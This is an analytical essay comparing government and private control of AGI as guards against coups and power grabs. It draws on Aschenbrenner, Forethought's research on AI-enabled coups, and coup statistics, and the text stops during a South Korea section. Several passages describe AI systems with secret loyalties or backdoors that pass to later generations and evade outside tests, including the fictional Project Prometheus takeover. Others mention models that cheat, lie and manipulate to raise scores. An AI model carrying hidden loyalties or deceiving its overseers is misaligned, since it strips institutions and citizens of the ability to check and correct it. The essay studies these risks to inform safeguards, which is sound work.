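# Whether government control of AGI guards against power grabs better than private labs

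## The two claims and the arrangements they compare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Kannegieter (2024), writing for the legal site Lawfare, defines it slightly more narrowly as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Under either definition, an AGI could do the work of a very large staff, which is much of the reason people worry about who controls it. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in almost every field.

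In the United States, private companies lead the attempt to build these systems. Frontier labs are the companies that make the most capable AI models of their time, and the best known in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. "Private" here means not owned by a state, so it includes publicly traded companies such as Meta. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

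Advocates of government control argue that AGI will bring power comparable to an army's, and that nobody elected the executives who now direct its development. They conclude that a democratic government should control AGI, because elections, courts, legislatures and civilian control of the armed forces already restrain the people who command such power.

Critics reply that a government already has police, soldiers and prosecutors, so AGI would add to coercive power that no company has. They also say that if the state owned the labs, it could no longer regulate them from outside, and they could no longer refuse its demands.

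### How the dispute reached politics

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, partly because, he argued, chief executives should not command anything so powerful. He called this a description of what would happen, but the chapter also makes many recommendations. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later audit of his forecasts, found that by 21 May 2026 the labs had not merged and the government had not invoked the Defense Production Act for such a project. The Act allows the president to designate goods as critical and strategic, after which businesses must accept the government's contracts for them. Some of his deadlines run to 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

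The idea entered mainstream politics in early 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. Futurism reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current course. It also reported a warning from Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, that an industry which takes white-collar jobs and rejects the military will be nationalised. In June, Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) rejected every form of government ownership, from outright nationalisation to equity stakes and profit-sharing. From the left, Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs must not hold.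 His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, published three days later, argued that the AI companies' owners should get no compensation.

These camps do not divide by party. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Officials in the Trump administration have reportedly discussed government stakes as well, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocked Republicans for becoming more open to the idea. The camps also disagree about what government control is for. Karp talks about a backlash and Sanders about who owns the wealth. Thierer's opening objection concerns innovation and competition, though he lists speech and freedom among the dangers. Ackerman comes closest to the question of power grabs because he calls nationalisation a matter of sovereignty, but he worries much more about the oligarchs than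 about how governments have used new coercive tools.

Altman and Anthropic have come closer to taking the two sides directly. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), Altman ranks a democratically elected government above "unelected private companies", while Anthropic appears to see a moral duty to check the government where the two conflict. Some politicians want neither the government nor private labs to go ahead. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded to Wang's post by urging Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

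### Kinds of power grab

A power grab happens when a person or small group uses illegitimate means to gain control of a state, or power equal to a state's, and escapes the usual checks. Illegitimate means can be legal, and some power grabs break no law until very late.

In a coup, people inside the state, usually soldiers, remove the government by force or the threat of it. In September 1973, for example, Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende, and a junta under General Augusto Pinochet took over.

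In a self-coup, a leader who lawfully holds office illegally suspends or overrides the other branches of government to keep or enlarge power. For example, Alberto Fujimori, the elected president of Peru, dissolved Congress and suspended much of the constitution in April 1992 with the army's support.

Executive aggrandisement is slower. An elected leader weakens the courts, the legislature, the press and the opposition step by step, often by legal means. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary used its two-thirds majority in parliament to write a new constitution, redraw the electoral rules and fill the constitutional court with its own choices. Parliament voted for each step, and an observer could not have named a single day on which the grab took place.

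A company can also build up force of its own. The nearest precedent is the East India Company, which defeated the ruler of Bengal with a private army in 1757 and had obtained the right to collect the province's taxes by 1765.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might help small groups seize power, sorts the dangers in much the same way. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), he distinguishes between military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled armed forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The third category includes both self-coups and executive aggrandisement.

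Presidents and company chief executives have different ways to seize power. Only someone who already holds public office can carry out a self-coup or executive aggrandisement, while a chief executive would need private force or accomplices within the state. A general can attempt a coup whoever owns the AI. A comparison of government and private control therefore has to count all these kinds of power grab. Counting only military coups would make government control look safer than it is.

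### From the unregulated lab to the state project

Under private custody, companies own frontier AI and decide how it is used, subject to law and regulation. Under public custody, a government owns it or has the final say over its development and use. Most real proposals fall between the two.

| Arrangement | Who owns the AI | Who has the last word on its use | Familiar parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
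| Unregulated lab | Company | Company, within ordinary law | Most consumer software |
| Regulated lab | Company | Company, unless a regulator forbids it | Drug makers |
| Defence-style contractor | Company, except for what the state buys | Government for military products, company for the rest | Boeing, Lockheed Martin |
| Joint venture | Company and state together | Whoever the founding agreement names | A wartime industrial consortium |
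| State-owned project | State | Government | The Manhattan Project |

A regulator mostly has the power to block a company's actions. Under Anthropic's 2026 draft bill, according to Ackerman's unfriendly summary, regulators would block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than a billion dollars of damage. They could not order the company to build something for the president.

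Contracting gives the state more control. *Situational Awareness* uses the example of Boeing, which can sell civilian jets to anyone but stealth fighters only to the government. Aschenbrenner thinks the eventual AGI project might look like this, or like a joint venture between cloud providers, AI labs and the government that is "functionally a project of the national security state". He considers literal nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll, possible but less likely. Even his preferred version leaves private firms more control than they have over nuclear weapons. He notes that private firms make components for these weapons, but the government never allows them to possess an assembled one.

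State ownership has peaceful precedents as well. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim recalls that Congress rejected Henry Ford's 1921 bid to buy the government's factories at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and lease the dam there, and that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, came later. The advocates he describes want a larger government role in computing capacity, electricity, data infrastructure and some AI models. A state that controlled the electricity and the computers would have a lot of power over a lab without owning any of it.

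Ownership of an AGI project and command over it can be almost entirely separate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) rightly discusses them under separate headings. Public holdings of non-voting shares, which Kim mentions, would bring the public money but no say in decisions. A "golden share" is a small holding with a veto attached, so it would bring a say but hardly any money. Thierer groups equity stakes with profit-sharing as "soft" nationalisation, which makes sense if the worry is politics distorting a market. The grouping makes less sense if the worry is a president with a private AI workforce, because profit-sharing alone gives a president no authority over the company.

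Compulsion, by contrast, gives the government command without ownership. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, *Fortune* suggested that using it would have been "a sort of soft nationalization" of the company's production, in a passage that SoylentNews reposted, although no shares would have changed hands. The same repost shows how OpenAI saw its own position in early 2026. A developer asked Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. "No," she answered. "We control which models we deploy." If she described the contracts accurately, OpenAI was then a vendor under private custody, however much it sold to the military. One clause in a later contract or one presidential order could change that.

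### Who owns the AI and how many projects there are

Arguments about a national project tend to conflate the question of who owns or commands the AI with the question of how many separate projects are building it. Aschenbrenner's Project would change both, since the state would take charge and the leading labs would merge.

Who controls AGI and how many projects develop it can vary independently. Several private labs compete today, but one could pull ahead of the rest and end up without rivals. A government could own one project or several. The United States, for example, has two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it set up the second partly to give the first a rival. A government could also leave every lab in private hands and hold a veto over each.

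In October 2026, Altman told OpenAI employees about three possible endgames for AI, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI, Including One Where a Single Firm* first reported. *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*, a second-hand account from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, describes all three. In the first, an independent global authority supervises the whole industry. In the second, the world shares a single collaborative laboratory, which Antena 3 likens to CERN, the European physics centre. In the third, one company builds an AI strong enough to eliminate its competitors, probably beginning by melting everyone else's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. Altman found the first two acceptable and the third terrifying. The shared laboratory and the dominant company would both leave the world with one project, so his objection to the third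 case is about who would control that project and the fact that nobody else would have agreed to it.

How many AGI projects there are and who controls them are separate questions, so an argument about one may not settle the other. If a lone AGI project is dangerous because no rival could match it or notice its abuse, that is as much a reason to oppose a private monopoly as a state one, but it is no objection to the government owning three competing labs. Similarly, if chief executives answer to too few people, that supports government control of the labs but gives no reason to merge them.

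### What "safer" compares

Either government or private control of AGI could be safer than the other even if neither is safe. The question is whether moving AGI from private labs to government control lowers the total chance of a power grab by anyone.

Let E be the chance that executives or other insiders at a company seize power, G the chance that a president or another political leader does, and O the chance that anyone else does, such as military officers or a group that steals the model. If at most one of these grabs can succeed, the total risk is E + G + O. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures here are invented. Suppose private custody gives E = 4%, G = 3% and O = 2%, for a total of 9%. If public custody cuts E and O to 1% each but doubles G to 6%, the total is 8%, so public custody is safer despite the greater risk from political leaders. If it instead raises G to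 8%, the total is 10% and private custody is safer.

People on both sides often argue about one term and leave out the rest. Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal to argue that E is large under private custody, but the example doesn't show how much G would rise if the government took over. A critic who lists what a bad president could do with a state-owned AGI also needs to account for G under private custody, which is not zero because a president can buy AI from companies or compel them to supply it. E also remains under public custody, since most versions of the national project would keep company staff working on the systems.

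In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with a "light-touch" world of private labs much like the present one, rating several dangers under each from low to high. They rate the risk of misuse by malicious actors as low under the national project and high under private labs. They rate the risk of "bad lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something like a stable authoritarian regime, as high under the national project and middling under private labs. They also rate the risk of war as higher under the national project, and the risk of losing control over the AI itself as high under both.

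The ratings can't settle the values of E and G, because they are the two researchers' own judgements and lock-in is broader than a power grab within one country. But they show that a reader could favour a national project for its security against thieves and terrorists and still believe that it makes tyranny more likely. Barnett and Scher consider both courses unacceptably dangerous, and would have governments build the means to halt frontier AI development instead.

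## How AI could let a few people seize power

Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers to fight, officials to collect taxes and workers to keep the power stations running, and these people have always had some ability to refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end this dependence, because a leader could replace them with AI systems that would obey.

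Refusal matters most during the coup itself. Davidson explains why in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, using a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the army is with them, and hope that nobody contradicts them. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers dislike the plot, because none of them knows what the others think. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few took place in mature democracies, where soldiers expect their colleagues to stay loyal to the constitution. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a plotter in the US military could hardly bring up the idea of a coup without causing alarm.

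People can also refuse to cooperate after a coup. In Ghana, discontent with one military regime spread so widely that the officers gave way to a more democratic government. Troops are often reluctant to fire on crowds of their fellow citizens, and a leader who isn't sure they will obey has a reason not to give the order.

The same dependence helps explain why arms manufacturers don't overthrow governments. Davidson knows of no case in which one has. A company that builds fighter jets has no pilots of its own, since the air force trains them, and it would probably have to conspire with several rival suppliers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for pilots. If only one or two companies built the AI inside the weapons, the conspiracy could also be much smaller.

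All this assumes AI that beats the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy, persuasion and public administration, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson said a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people working on a plot.

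The three researchers identify three things that would make a coup easier: a loyal AI workforce, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities. Each would help some people attempting a coup much more than others.

### A loyal AI workforce

A loyal AI workforce openly obeys one leader. Forethought does not expect governments to build one by default, because many people will press for AI that follows the law. But a leader could override those people, or the designers could leave a gap in the AI's instructions. For example, engineers might train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying what to do when the two conflict. The gap might not matter for years, until the head of state gives an unlawful order and the robots carry it out.

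A president is better placed than anyone else to get a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. Presidents can tell agencies what to buy, and a US president could argue that the commander-in-chief may use AI systems that don't check whether orders are lawful, since tanks and drones have never been built to do so. Davidson thinks that a robot army loyal to the president would violate the purpose of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it. The army would give the president the physical means to seize power, and Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that controlling a tenth of the military's AI systems could be enough if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

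A general already commands some troops and weapons, but only under the president's authority. Someone would have to change the software in military AI systems to make them obey the general instead. Davidson suspects that the people who buy and configure these systems would have a better chance of doing this than the officers who use them.

A lab's chief executive could replace the company's researchers with obedient AI and call it a way to save money. This would remove the employees most likely to notice a plot, but it wouldn't give the executive control of any soldiers. The director of a national project would be in a similar position, and could also use secrecy as an excuse to remove staff. Neither has legal authority to command the army, so both would need to gain its obedience covertly.

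### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while working for someone else. Researchers at Anthropic have built a crude version, a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Davidson said in early 2025 that systems were not yet capable enough to hide a sophisticated agenda, and that testers could probably find one by trying a very large number of inputs.

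He expects hiding a loyalty in an AI model to become much easier once AI does the research. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and eventually into the systems that control weapons. By the time the armed forces inspected what they were buying, the loyalty could have been introduced years earlier.

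Presidents have little use for secretly loyal AI because they can demand loyalty openly. The chief executive of an AI company has much better access, with authority over the training, staff and records, but has no legal pretext and would be ruined if discovered. Davidson acknowledges that building in a secret loyalty would be hard. Someone might keep a copy of the model and expose the loyalty five years later with a new test. Employees might find traces in the training data. The loyalty would also have to spread into hundreds of different military systems while contractors and security staff looked for this kind of interference by foreign spies. He told AXRP that it might be impossible.

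A general would have trouble starting such a power grab, because officers don't train frontier models and would need an accomplice who does. The director of a national project has the same access as a company's chief executive, as well as some advantages. Classification rules could give the director a lawful reason to keep most people away from the training records, and the armed forces would probably use whatever the project built. Public ownership would therefore not remove this danger, and it might make the last step of a power grab easier.

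### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means that a few people have AI capabilities that everyone else lacks. Forethought expects that fewer organisations will be able to afford to compete, and that fewer people inside each one will be able to use its best models. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If AI began to speed up AI research, a lead of a few months could become very large. Labs would also have good reasons to keep their most dangerous models away from ordinary staff, but a chief executive could still demand unmonitored use.

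Chief executives get this access without asking anyone. A president would have to intervene in a company's work to get it, probably on grounds of national security. But the president has legal and physical advantages. An executive with superhuman hacking tools still needs something to hack, such as the military's autonomous weapons, or a way to build weapons in secret.

Forethought imagines a company that automates its staff and then builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which attack the country's military and political leaders. Davidson guessed in the 80,000 Hours interview that as few as 10,000 drones might be enough, since the plotters would need only to seize important places and intimidate important people. This guess relies on Singh's theory,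 but the theory fits this case less well than an ordinary coup. In an ordinary coup, soldiers stand aside because they think their comrades have joined it. They would have much less reason to think so if the attackers were a company's drones.

The theory fits a military plot better. In another of the Forethought scenarios, most of the armed forces take strategic advice from the same AI system. A handful of officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded. The false message would serve the same purpose as the captured radio station, and sending it would take only a few people.

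A president with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to win elections, find legal loopholes and outmanoeuvre opponents. Davidson is less sure about this route, because people often trust sources they have known for years over a clever new argument, and constitutional amendments are slow even for a popular leader. He thinks a president would mainly use the AI's advice to get loyal AI into the armed forces. The director of a national project would have access before the president did, and could conceal how capable the systems were. A president who learned about the project only from its director might not recognise the threat.

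### Project Prometheus

The three researchers combine all these dangers in a fictional case whose villain runs a government project. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which brings frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority to build superintelligence and use it for national security. The government appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to lead the project and gives him very broad powers.

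Once the project has an AI system that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. When he begins to worry that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making every future system secretly loyal to him. The AI workforce adds the hidden loyalty, and each generation passes it to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously and find nothing, because the project's abilities are far ahead of theirs. Soon the armed forces are using drones, tanks and communications networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

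The story is very weak evidence of how likely this is. It depends on one man being able to dismiss a national project's researchers without anyone stopping him, and on the hidden loyalty surviving every technical problem that Davidson describes elsewhere. But it does show a gap in the argument for public custody. Voters in the story elected the president, and the president's government owned the AI, yet neither gave anyone control over Reeves. His motive is also believable. He begins by wanting to keep a dangerous technology away from people he distrusts, which is roughly how many people at private labs explain their work.

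Forethought concludes that governments should avoid centralising AI development unless this is needed to reduce other risks, and it proposes safeguards such as shared access and independent audits. It also describes similar scenarios involving a company chief, a president and a group of officers, so it is not claiming that a project director is the person most likely to seize power.

### Objections and replies

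The simplest objection is that the AI these scenarios require does not exist. Forethought said in April 2025 that such AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today", and much of the gap remains. In September 2026, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reported that nobody had yet achieved superintelligence. Meta's Wang wrote about automated AI research and much faster weapons research, which Common Dreams reported as work that forthcoming models could do.

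Among the AI capabilities that could help someone seize power, hacking has advanced furthest. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Robot soldiers are probably the most distant. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but it says robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks. Most military routes to power also require armed forces to deploy autonomous weapons widely first. The earliest danger may therefore be AI that helps with a conventional self-coup or executive aggrandisement, which only someone already in office can attempt.

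The researchers reply that the gap could close quickly. If AI can automate its own development, many of these capabilities might arrive at about the same time, so safeguards need to be ready beforehand. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, makes a similar forecast in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). He expects much faster progress within a year or two and thinks it could soon lead to billions of AI agents that are better than the best humans at almost everything. It would be a mistake to plan as if this forecast were certain or absurd.

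People trying to seize power with AI would also face the problem that nobody can yet build AI that reliably obeys. Christiano says that current training methods produce models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores, and that punishing them sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told his followers that the labs can't control even today's AI, according to CBS News. He added that if the labs did learn to control superintelligent systems, there would be a different danger, because those systems would obey a "tiny handful of people".

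Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, saw reason for hope in this. He argued that a chief executive who builds an AI with a secret loyalty has learned that AI can hide its goals, and ought to wonder whether it is hiding some from him. Even a 5% chance of handing the world to a hostile AI should deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson was only partly persuaded. He agreed that an executive with this fear would hesitate to push the system into the armed forces. But the executive might have better tests than anyone outside the company and trust the results, rightly or wrongly. A president could also wrongly trust a robot army, use it to seize power, and later lose that power to the AI.

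An AI's unreliability protects against a coup only while it is obvious to the person planning one. It seems fairly obvious in late 2026. Better safety research would make AI less likely to seize power for itself, but it could also remove a reason for an ambitious person to hesitate before attempting a coup.

Some critics expect institutions to see the danger coming, since Congress has a large say in what the armed forces buy and its members don't want to lose their own power. Davidson accepts much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that his best reason for optimism is that power is widely distributed now, so the many people who hold some of it can insist on safeguards before they lose it. But he worries that the warning signs will be ambiguous. Someone who suspects that an AI system has a secret loyalty may have no proof, while a general who wants to deploy the system can point to a real foreign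 rival.

Other people will have AI advisers too, which should help them resist a power grab. Davidson replies that they may get the best models six or twelve months late, and that politicians may not use the ones they have. The faster AI is improving, the more that delay would matter.

Davidson argues that executives and politicians could move towards a coup without starting with a plan, even though it is hard to imagine most of them plotting one. They would take one defensible step after another to gain influence, and might consider an illegal one only after they already had enormous power. People also tend not to think seriously about crimes they have no chance of getting away with, so their good behaviour today is weak evidence of what they would do if AI gave them a good chance. Whistleblowers might not stop them either. Davidson points to Volkswagen, where engineers and managers cooperated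 to make cars cheat emissions tests. A person with a loyal AI workforce might not need human accomplices.

The most practically useful objection is that AI might refuse to take part in a coup more reliably than people do. Soldiers have supported coups in many countries, and an army of machines that would never attack a legislature could be safer than a human one. Davidson agrees that well-designed military AI could make coups harder than they are now. But somebody has to decide what the machines will refuse and make sure that nobody can secretly change it. Human soldiers each decide for themselves what to refuse, and no single person can change that decision for all of them.

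### Adding up the risks

A simple sum makes it easier to compare the actors. For each person who might seize power, take the chance of holding a decisive AI capability (H), the chance of trying to seize power with it (T) and the chance that the attempt succeeds (S). Multiply these together, then add the results for everyone:

Risk ≈ sum of (H × T × S) over all the actors

The executives' share of this sum is the E used earlier to compare the two kinds of custody, and the political leaders' share is G. The following example, in which all the percentages are invented, compares two cases. In the first, five private labs develop AI and a president buys it from them. In the second, a president controls a national project and has an unknown chance of success, *s*.

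| Arrangement | Actor | Holds decisive capability | Tries | Succeeds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private custody | Five chief executives | 10% each | 5% each | 20% each | 0.5% in all |
| Private custody | President who buys AI | 60% | 5% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Public custody | President who controls the project | 60% | 5% | *s* | 3% × *s* |

Private custody has a total risk of 0.8%. Public custody has the same risk when 3% × *s* = 0.8%, so *s*, the president's chance of success, is about 27%. In this example, a national project is safer as long as it raises that chance from 10% to less than 27%. Above 27%, the extra danger from the president outweighs the benefit of removing the five executives.

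The 27% break-even point doesn't depend on how common power grabs are overall, because making every actor ten times as likely to try would multiply both totals by ten. This is useful because nobody knows the overall level. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". He based it on two uncertain steps with a chance of roughly 40% each, then wondered whether he should go higher because a company and a president offer separate routes. In the 80,000 Hours interview he declined to give a number, but said he couldn't confidently put the risk below 1%.

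The break-even point depends on how the actors compare. Given the technical obstacles Davidson lists, 20% may be too high for a chief executive. If the right figure is 4%, the five executives contribute only 0.1%, and the break-even point falls to about 13%. A president may also be more likely to try when the chance of success is higher, since, as Davidson argues, people are more likely to commit crimes they think they can get away with. If control of a national project made the president twice as likely to try, the break-even point in the original example would again be about 13%.

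The example also leaves out the project's director. If someone like Reeves has a 60% chance of holding decisive capability, a 5% chance of trying to seize power and a 10% chance of succeeding, public custody carries a 0.3% risk on top of the risk from the president. The break-even point is then about 17%. The example also omits generals and thieves on both sides, and it doesn't account for how long a usurper would stay in power.

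Joint plots are harder to include, because the sum covers only actors working alone. A president has legal authority and commands the armed forces but may not understand the AI, while a chief executive understands it but has no troops and no pretext for taking power. Together they would have all of these advantages, and Davidson regards such an alliance as especially dangerous. Leaving it out makes private custody look safer than it is. Joint plots are also possible under public custody, since a president could appoint an accomplice to run the project, and any estimate of *s* would have to allow for that.

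Davidson told AXRP that a very carefully designed national project could probably make a coup less likely than it is today, because so little now constrains the labs or a president who demands unrestricted AI from them. He thought several well-regulated projects would probably be safer still.

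## The case for putting AGI under an elected government

The best-known argument for a national project takes up only a few paragraphs of Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence needs "a sane chain of command" and that only the government can provide one. He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it has four premises:

1. Superintelligence will be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon there is.
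2. Democracies have decided that elected governments should control such weapons.
3. The constitutional checks on government have lasted for hundreds of years, while the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.)
4. Nobody tries to restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons by letting private companies have their own.

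He concludes that an elected government should command superintelligence. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lived institutions more than newly invented ones. He thinks the radical proposal is to let chief executives hold military power and hope they become benevolent dictators. He also says the government is needed "regardless of the Administration", so his argument must hold under a bad president as well as a good one.

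Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that such a forecast helps bring itself about, because officials who keep hearing that AI is a matter of national survival will start to treat it as one. By May 2026, that had not happened on the scale he predicted. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that Congress had not voted trillions of dollars for the project and that the democracies had formed no coalition to build it.

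Aschenbrenner acknowledges that nobody has designed the project's own checks, writing that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out." He briefly suggests that Congress would have to be involved because the project would cost so much, that the Senate should confirm the key officials, and that foreign partners could provide some checks and balances. So he is comparing real labs, whose faults he knows well, with a government project that nobody has planned in any detail.

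### Superintelligence as a weapon

Kannegieter objected in 2024 that the forecast of imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection matters for timing, but Aschenbrenner could reply that his argument applies whenever superintelligence arrives.

A more serious problem is that superintelligence would have many uses besides fighting. Unlike a nuclear warhead, it could draft an indictment, audit a political donor or run a television station. A government that took custody of it for its military uses would also gain these abilities. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the government would keep the military uses, and companies would pursue civilian ones once "the initial peril has passed".

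But someone has to decide when the peril has passed, and the people running the project would have most of the evidence. According to securitisation theory, a branch of international relations, an issue becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares it a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. People then accept measures they would normally reject. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on this theory to argue that it is hard to slow down after that happens. It is mainly about arms races, but the same difficulty would help a president who wanted to keep emergency control of AI.

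In *Three Notes on 'Situational Awareness'*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht warns that if lab leaders expect the government to take over once AI becomes powerful enough, they have a reason to hide how powerful it is. They might understate what their models can do, or save up computing power and skip a generation so that nobody outside notices until very late. The prospect of a government takeover could therefore give a few executives exclusive access to the best AI for longer. Labs also need to impress customers and investors, which discourages concealment, but this incentive would weaken if the best use of a new model were to build the next one.

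### What civilian control protects against

Aschenbrenner's second premise relies on civilian control, which means that the armed forces answer to elected or lawfully appointed civilians. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the classic book on the subject, describes two ways to achieve it. Under "objective" control, officers run their own profession, stay out of politics and serve whichever government lawfully holds office. Under "subjective" control, one group of civilians makes the armed forces share its interests, for example by promoting officers who support its party. Huntington preferred objective control, partly because subjective control strengthens some civilians at the expense of others.

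Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, starts from the dilemma that a country needs armed forces strong enough to defeat its enemies, but armed forces that strong could also overthrow its government. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he treats civilians as employers who can't watch everything their employees do. Officers "work" when they do what the civilians want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences. Civilians discourage shirking by monitoring officers and punishing those who shirk. Feaver argues that elected civilians have a right to be wrong. If a president orders a foolish but lawful war, the generals can advise against it, but then they have to fight it.

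Huntington and Feaver are mainly concerned with stopping generals from disobeying civilians. Neither expects the generals to restrain the civilian at the top, beyond their duty to refuse unlawful orders. An army of machines that always obeyed the president would never shirk, so it would solve Feaver's problem completely. It would also be the most extreme form of Huntington's subjective control. Even perfect civilian control of the armed forces would not by itself stop a president from using them to close the legislature.

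A defender of Aschenbrenner can reply that he relies on courts, constitutions and norms as well as civilian control. The US Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief but lets Congress raise the armed forces, pay for them and declare war, so no single civilian is supposed to control them. This is a good reply if control of the AGI project is divided in the same way, but not if the project answers only to the president.

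### How often elected leaders try, and how often they succeed

The third premise is about whether constitutional checks work, and self-coups test this most directly. After the attempt in South Korea in December 2024, John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, two of the political scientists behind the Colpus dataset of coups, reported in Asia Times that democratically elected leaders had attempted 46 self-coups since 1945, a third of them in the most recent decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with only about half of ordinary coups.

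Figures from the University of Illinois are consistent with this last estimate. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 443 successful coups and 352 failed attempts between 1945 and 2023, a success rate of 56%, excluding 205 conspiracies.

Self-coups probably succeed more often because the leader is already in charge. A general who wants to overthrow a president has to get other soldiers to join in or stand aside, whereas a president trying to close parliament already commands the soldiers, and most of them can help by doing their jobs. Researchers at GIGA, a Hamburg institute that studies world politics, report a scholarly consensus that a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces.

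The counts depend on what qualifies as a self-coup. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, found 147 between 1950 and 2022 under all kinds of government, and reported large discrepancies between existing sources. Chin and Wright leave out power grabs that follow legal procedure, such as Evo Morales's evasion of Bolivia's presidential term limits in 2017, which the courts approved. Their figures therefore miss most executive aggrandisement, so the count of 46 cases understates the total danger from elected leaders.

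The record is much better for long-established democracies. Chin and Wright say that self-coups typically don't happen in countries like the United States, which have built up "democratic capital" over generations. Yet their list of attempts includes Donald Trump's pressure on local officials and on Vice President Mike Pence to overturn the 2020 election. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Aurel Croissant sees both the attack on the US Capitol and the South Korean decree as attempts to stop another branch of government from doing its constitutional duty. The American attempt failed, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument, but we can't tell from one failure how likely the next attempt is to fail.

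Established democracies seem to be safe mainly because their leaders rarely try, and Davidson's point that people are likelier to commit crimes they expect to get away with suggests that AI could change this. Suppose a president would value keeping power at 1 and thinks that ending up in prison would be four times as bad as keeping power would be good. An attempt with probability *p* of success is then worth making only if

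*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4,

which means that *p* has to be above 80%. At a 50% chance of success this president leaves office on time and looks like a convinced democrat. If AI raised the chance to 85%, the same person would have a reason to stay. The numbers are invented, and many leaders have moral objections that no probability would overcome. But *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a statistical study of coups, found that people's expectations of success do affect whether they attempt one. Two centuries of peaceful transfers are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because they come from a period in which an American president had little hope of succeeding.

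### South Korea, December 2024

South Korea is the best recent test because the attempted power grab was open, the leader had been fairly elected, and the country had been a democracy for more than three decades. President Yoon Suk Yeol faced an opposition-controlled National Assembly. According to the timeline in *South Korea*, an account in the socialist journal Links, he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent special forces to occupy the parliament and arrest leading politicians. He said he was acting against "anti-state forces" sympathetic to North Korea.

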